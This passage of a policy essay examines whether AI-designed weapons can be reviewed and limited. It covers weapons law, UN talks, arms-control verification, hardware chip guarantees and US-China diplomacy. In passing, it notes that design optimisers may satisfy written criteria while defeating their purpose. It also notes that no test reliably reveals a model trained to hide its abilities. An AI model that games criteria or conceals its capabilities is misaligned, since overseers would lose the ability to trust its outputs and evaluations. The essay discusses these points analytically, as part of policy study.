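The lawyers would have no reason to ask whether the drone threatened a rival's second-strike capability, because humanitarian law does not protect nuclear deterrents. An accurate drone that attacked only missile submarines, far from any civilians, might pass review easily. Lawyers applying Article 36 can therefore stop a cruel or indiscriminate weapon, but they would probably approve many of the weapons most likely to start a nuclear crisis.

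The number of designs would cause a more practical problem. If the AI produced 10,000 designs a week and each review took a team of lawyers and engineers one week, the navy would need 10,000 teams. If only ten designs a week went on to a prototype, ten teams would be enough, but nobody would have reviewed the other 9,990 at the study stage. The lawyers could instead review the AI's instructions for generating and rejecting designs. This seems sensible for an initial screening, but a program that searches for high scores may find designs that meet the written legal criteria while defeating their purpose. The gravitational-wave search similarly found detectors that worked only at the frequencies it checked.

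If nobody could explain how the sensor worked, the review would depend even more on trials. Article 36 does not require an explanation, so a state could approve the drone on test results alone. The lawyers could refuse approval if they could not predict where the drone would fail, but a government under pressure might overrule them. The problem would be worse with a weapon that injured people in a way doctors did not understand, because nobody could properly judge whether the suffering was unnecessary.

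AI also complicates rules that depend on what a designer intended. Suppose an AI system optimised a laser to disable cameras, and the laser also permanently blinded anyone who looked at it. The engineers could claim that nobody had specifically designed it to blind people. That excuse should weaken if they learn of the effect and field the weapon anyway. If the laser worked partly because it blinded soldiers, a reviewer could reasonably treat blinding as one of its combat functions, whatever the AI was originally optimising for.

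### What the UN is discussing now

UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons have made some progress but do not cover how people or AI systems design weapons. According to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text defining these weapons. In November, a conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which 163 states had called for.

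*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) explains that the talks concern only weapons that choose their own targets. They would therefore not cover a missile designed entirely by AI if a person aimed it. The ICRC also wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. This ban could cover some designs that nobody understands, but only for autonomous weapons.

The separate UN discussion of military AI has a wider scope. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024) covers the whole life cycle of military AI, including its design, development and testing. This wording refers to how people build and use an AI system, not to weapons the system might design. It could be stretched to cover AI used in a weapons laboratory, since that is also a military use. But the resolution never mentions weapons research, and it mostly encourages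 states to hold discussions and assess risks.

The Secretary-General's 2025 summary has a similar emphasis. The military applications it lists include intelligence, command, logistics, procurement and training, but not the invention of weapons. Its closest reference to that is a concern about biological weapons. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted for human control over nuclear command systems that include AI, and for informal talks on military AI in Geneva, according to *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Russia and the United States voted against both resolutions.

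Civilian AI rules may not cover future weapons either. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) describes a November resolution that covers only non-military uses, although weapons laboratories already use commercial models. When a UN committee discussed military AI in October, the United States objected that the UN was the wrong place to debate military superintelligence, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. Supporters of international rules plan to continue the discussion at a summit on responsible military AI in Nairobi in April 2027.

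## Could states limit AI weapons research and check compliance?

States could probably limit the testing and production of many AI-designed weapons, because other countries can see much of that activity for themselves. Limits on the research would be far harder to check. An inspector who could tell what a rival's AI was designing would usually learn a lot more than that, and few governments would allow it.

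### Inspections that reveal too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that arms agreements are rare because the inspections needed to rule out cheating would also help a rival attack. A state can always prove its honesty by letting inspectors go everywhere, but inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to strike the base, or how weak the state's other forces are.

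An agreement therefore has to meet two conditions. Monitoring must be thorough enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If *m* is the lowest level of monitoring that deters cheating and *s* is the highest level that is safe for the inspected state, an agreement is possible only when

*m* ≤ *s*

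In a much simplified version of their model, suppose a state would gain 3 units by cheating undetected and lose 1 if caught. Cheating has no expected gain once inspectors would catch it at least 75% of the time. If the banned weapon were worth 9 units, they would have to catch it at least 90% of the time. A more decisive surprise weapon therefore requires more intrusive inspections. If a state could safely accept only inspections that catch cheating up to 80% of the time, it could join an agreement on the weaker weapon but not on the stronger one.

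Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries, and this failure contributed to the 2003 war.

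Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not armies or air forces, because they could count one another's large ships by spying. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of world military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off therefore arises in very important cases, though it did not necessarily cause all that spending.

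### Medicines or missiles

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses of 24 military technologies, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use each one. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

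| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: spying or limited inspections can be enough |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: states need thorough inspections and have accepted them | Drones, cyberweapons and space systems: agreements have almost always failed |

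Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone" for arms control, and they expect military AI to fall into it.

A large computing centre could be designing medicines or missiles, and its buildings, chips and power lines would look the same from outside. Both kinds of work might use the same general AI model to propose designs and similar physics simulations to test them. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to read the instructions users gave the AI and its results.

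If 1% of the centre's tasks concerned missiles, inspectors reading a random sample would need to read about 300 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one missile task. Nearly all the others they read would contain a drug company's trade secrets. If only one task in 1,000 concerned missiles, they would need to read about 3,000. They might also fail to recognise a missile task, since a study of how heat spreads through a new material could serve many purposes.

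Nuclear inspectors have an easier job than AI inspectors would, because a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's army. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. They want leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" that would make military AI easier to recognise. Its members might require digital watermarks, special chips or separate networks for AI in weapons, and withhold military AI technology from countries that refused.

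Companies might join to keep access to government customers. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because they could have lost up to $600 million a year if other countries had excluded them from trade.

A cartel of this kind would do little to limit weapons research. A watermark on the AI that steers a missile does not reveal whether another AI designed the missile. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that no country could use an early lead in AI to eliminate its rivals, and they accept that a large enough reward for secret cheating would make agreement impossible. So their cartel could work if AI brings ordinary improvements, but it would probably collapse if governments believed AI could produce wonder weapons.

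Their 2023 paper suggests limiting what states do rather than what they possess. States might promise, for example, never to interfere with one another's nuclear command systems. Other countries could respond to a violation only after the damage was done, which is a serious weakness if the first use of a new weapon could decide a war.

### Four points of control

States could try to limit AI weapons research directly, by restricting computing power or the tasks AI performs, or they could limit the physical work that follows.

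| Point of control | What others would monitor | What could evade it | Warning before fielding | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and AI training | Chips, computing centres and large training runs | Hidden chips, and stolen or existing models | The longest, but not about any particular weapon | Few from counting chips, many from studying training |
| Tasks given to AI | Instructions, simulations and results | Disguised tasks and unmonitored computers | Long, if inspectors recognise the task | The most |
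| Physical tests | Flights, sea trials and explosions | Simulation, software and tests that look routine | Often years for large weapons | Some data on performance |
| Production and deployment | Factories, bases and numbers of weapons | Software, small weapons and converted civilian factories | Months to a few years | Fairly few, if inspectors stay within agreed areas |

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an international register of advanced chips, chip factories and data centres, which inspectors would check at random. States could then cap each country's total computing power without any new technology in the chips. But a government could stay under the cap and move half its chips from developing medicines to developing missiles. It could also obey a limit on training runs and still use a model it had already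 trained to search for new weapons.

A ban on asking AI to design weapons would address the research itself. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a chip alone could enforce such a ban, because the harm often depends on what someone later does with the result. A search for flaws in a program looks the same whether the user wants to repair the program or attack it. A laboratory could also split a missile design into hundreds of ordinary problems in aerodynamics and materials. Bans on specific tasks are more promising. For example, machines that make DNA could block sequences from known dangerous pathogens.

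Limits on physical tests require much less access. Satellites and radar can detect missile launches, and an agreement could require advance notice of each one. In the fast version of the imaginary weapons programme discussed earlier, a rival that noticed the first test still had three and a half years before the weapon entered service. Test bans already restrain new nuclear weapons. However, limits on tests would not stop cyberweapons, or sensors that a navy could try out during ordinary exercises.

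Limits on production and deployment give less warning, but states have the most experience with them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles under highly intrusive inspections. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the two countries agreed to end those inspections after a set period, partly so that neither could study the other's bases indefinitely. A 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe restricted when and where inspectors could go.

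Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could similarly agree to keep their armed forces at about their present size, for example by not building huge fleets of drones. This would lessen the effect of many surprises that depend on numbers. It would not stop a state from using AI to improve its tactics or break into computers, and civilian drones might be easy to convert to military use.

Limits on tests and production look the most practical for physical weapons, since other countries can check compliance without understanding the research. These limits would barely restrict cyberweapons.

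### Chips that could vouch for their own use

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are an attempt to weaken the trade-off between checking and secrecy. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose security devices that would let a state prove a claim about its computing without revealing the rest. They would work as follows:

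1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip in a secure enclosure, together with a second chip called a guarantee processor.
2. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor. It records relevant facts, such as how much computing a training run used.
3. The guarantee processor signs its record with a secret digital key, so outsiders can check that the record is genuine.
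4. Thousands of devices combine their records into one general claim, for example that a training run stayed below an agreed limit. Inspectors see the claim but not the exact amount, the model or the data.
5. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases the key. It could also disable the AI chip permanently.
6. If the owner or a group of states has set rules, the guarantee processor blocks forbidden uses. It could also stop the chip from working unless the owner regularly installs an approved update, perhaps every three months.

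In the example of medicines and missiles, the centre might prove that it had run only an approved AI model with safeguards against weapons work, without inspectors having to read any of its tasks. But the safeguards might not recognise a disguised missile problem, so the proof would not rule out weapons work. A government would also have to put its own weapons laboratories under the system, which it would most want to exempt.

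Only some of the parts exist. Manufacturers already sell AI chips with "confidential computing", which encrypts data inside the chip and lets users verify some facts about how the chip is running. As of April 2025, according to Petrie and colleagues, this did not yet work for tasks spread over several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support them. Open designs for ordinary security chips also exist. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the guarantee processor as something manufacturers could add to future AI chips, either separately or as part of another component.

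The rest is still a proposal. Nobody has built an enclosure for AI chips that governments of rival states trust to resist a determined state, or set up an international body to oversee production. No existing test reliably shows what an AI model can do if its developer has trained it to hide its abilities. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security.

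Trust might be easier to achieve if each device contained two guarantee processors, one from each rival, and locked itself whenever the processors' outputs differed. In Aarne and Petrie's example, this would raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

Independent experts would also examine about one finished device in 1,000. If a state slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the experts would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. With only ten compromised devices, the chance would be about 1%. Sampling could therefore help prevent a secret training project, which would need many compromised devices. But a state that wanted to copy a powerful model out of the system might need to compromise only one device.

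### Preserving the balance of power, or only sovereignty

Aarne and Petrie describe two promises that such devices might support. One, a *balance of power guarantee*, would keep any major state from getting far ahead in AI. To do this, states could cap the computing power used to train models, share access to the best models, or give each bloc a veto over large new training runs. The veto would give weaker states some of the leverage that others hope to get from threatening sabotage, with less risk of war.

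A *sovereignty guarantee* would let the leader pull ahead but stop it from threatening other states' survival. The leader might promise not to develop technology that undermines nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy powerful non-nuclear weapons for attack. The leader would much prefer this kind of promise because it would keep most of the economic benefits of its lead.

The sovereignty guarantee deals more directly with surprise weapons, but it would be extremely hard to verify. States can limit a known threat, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missile defences in 1972. To rule out unknown threats, inspectors would eventually have to monitor a country's entire research system. Aarne and Petrie think this might become less impossible if AI running on monitored chips did most of the research. Autonomous military R&D could then be easier to inspect than human research, since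 nobody can keep a complete record of what human scientists think and discuss.

A weaker state would also take a big risk by accepting a sovereignty guarantee. By the time the leader could invent something unforeseen, the weaker state would have much less power to make the leader keep its promise. This is the same commitment problem that can lead to preventive war. The weaker state would do better to demand a balance of power guarantee while it still had military and economic leverage. But the leader would then have to give up far more than under a sovereignty guarantee.

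Rules built into the chips might help, because any change would need digital signatures from all or most members, so no state could cancel the rules alone. A state could still leave gradually by making new chips without the devices, but that would give the others time to react. Aarne and Petrie describe a more worrying case, where one state finds a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules and then refuses to sign the update that would fix it. They call both kinds of guarantee radical and speculative.

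### Drexler's verified defence

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, proposes using AI to strengthen defences instead of relying mainly on limits. In his essay *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he expects AI to bring "hypercapability", the ability to design, build and deploy complex systems very quickly and in huge numbers. He thinks no country could be confident of winning an AI arms race or of predicting its rivals' weapons, and that this uncertainty will make cooperation more attractive.

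Drexler wants governments to prepare plans that they could adopt quickly once the risks became too great to ignore, rather than change course now. Under these plans, rivals would build defences on a massive scale and accept lasting limits on their forces. They would check one another through "structured transparency", which reveals agreed facts and protects other secrets. They could start with imperfect verification systems and use them to help establish better ones. AI could also help negotiators find agreements too intricate for people to work out alone. The change might take years, or possibly only months.

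Uncertainty could just as easily push governments away from cooperation, because a country that cannot predict its rival's weapons may build more of its own as insurance. But Drexler's advice to prepare early is sensible even if cooperation is unlikely, since governments would have little time to design a verification system during a crisis.

His weakest premise is that defensive forces would remain defensive. Missile defence lets an attacker tolerate an imperfect first strike, so interceptors that protect a country could also make it more willing to attack.

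Drexler would counter this with verified limits on offensive weapons. However, if AI could quickly set up factories to build a million interceptors, those factories could probably switch to attack drones almost as fast. Inspectors would have to notice the switch, and other states would have to respond, before the new drones were ready. The plan therefore depends on very fast verification that rivals trust, which they do not have today.

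The proposal is more convincing for defences that are of little use in an attack. Drexler suggests using AI to produce software whose security others can verify. Limits on tests and production would miss cyberweapons, but such software could reduce the danger from them without making anyone's nuclear forces more vulnerable.

### Slowing the frontier

Proposals to slow frontier AI development would affect weapons research mainly indirectly. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

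An evaluator at an AI company could see how the company trains a model, but not how a weapons laboratory later uses it on a classified network. Slower AI development would still delay some military work, since the American weapons laboratories use commercial models. The delay would be shorter if the laboratories could get good results from models they already had, or if the Pentagon carried out its plans to train its own.

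An industry agreement could also leave one country's armed forces ahead. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the US government would have a strong reason to continue the work itself. Pacing would therefore restrain military projects only if governments accepted it for their own laboratories and could check that their rivals had done the same.

### Where policy stands in December 2026

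The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but they have not publicly agreed to limit weapons research or allow inspections of it. In September they announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to both governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government expected it in November.

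Public reports do not make clear whether that exchange took place. The Russian state news agency's report *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes a November speech by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He said the incident channel was still being set up and that he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that they agreed on basic guardrails, but this is best treated as unconfirmed. Two days later, the news analysis *As Trump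 basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) found that Trump had few concrete gains to show from the summit, judging by public announcements.

In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day the presidents met. Such export controls could slow Chinese military research by limiting its computing power, but they do not limit American research.

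Coe and Vaynman's argument helps explain why the two governments could agree on a dialogue and an incident channel, which require them to reveal little. For the same reason, these measures give little assurance. The channel could still prevent a misunderstanding, for example if AI agents attacked a foreign network without their government's knowledge. It would cover an accident in a secret weapons laboratory only if the government responsible chose to report it.

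More demanding agreements might become possible after a change of leaders. According to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) finds that uncertainty caused by domestic political change can make arms control possible between adversaries.

The main new measure in the United States is the accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. These measures might reveal that a company was doing weapons work, but they would not limit what a government laboratory did with the company's model.

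Some major AI companies have loosened their own rules on military uses and weapons. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses in January 2024, though it kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons. Google dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Such rules can in principle limit military research, because a company can refuse a customer or train its model to decline certain tasks. But a company can change its rules whenever it likes or make an exception for its own government.
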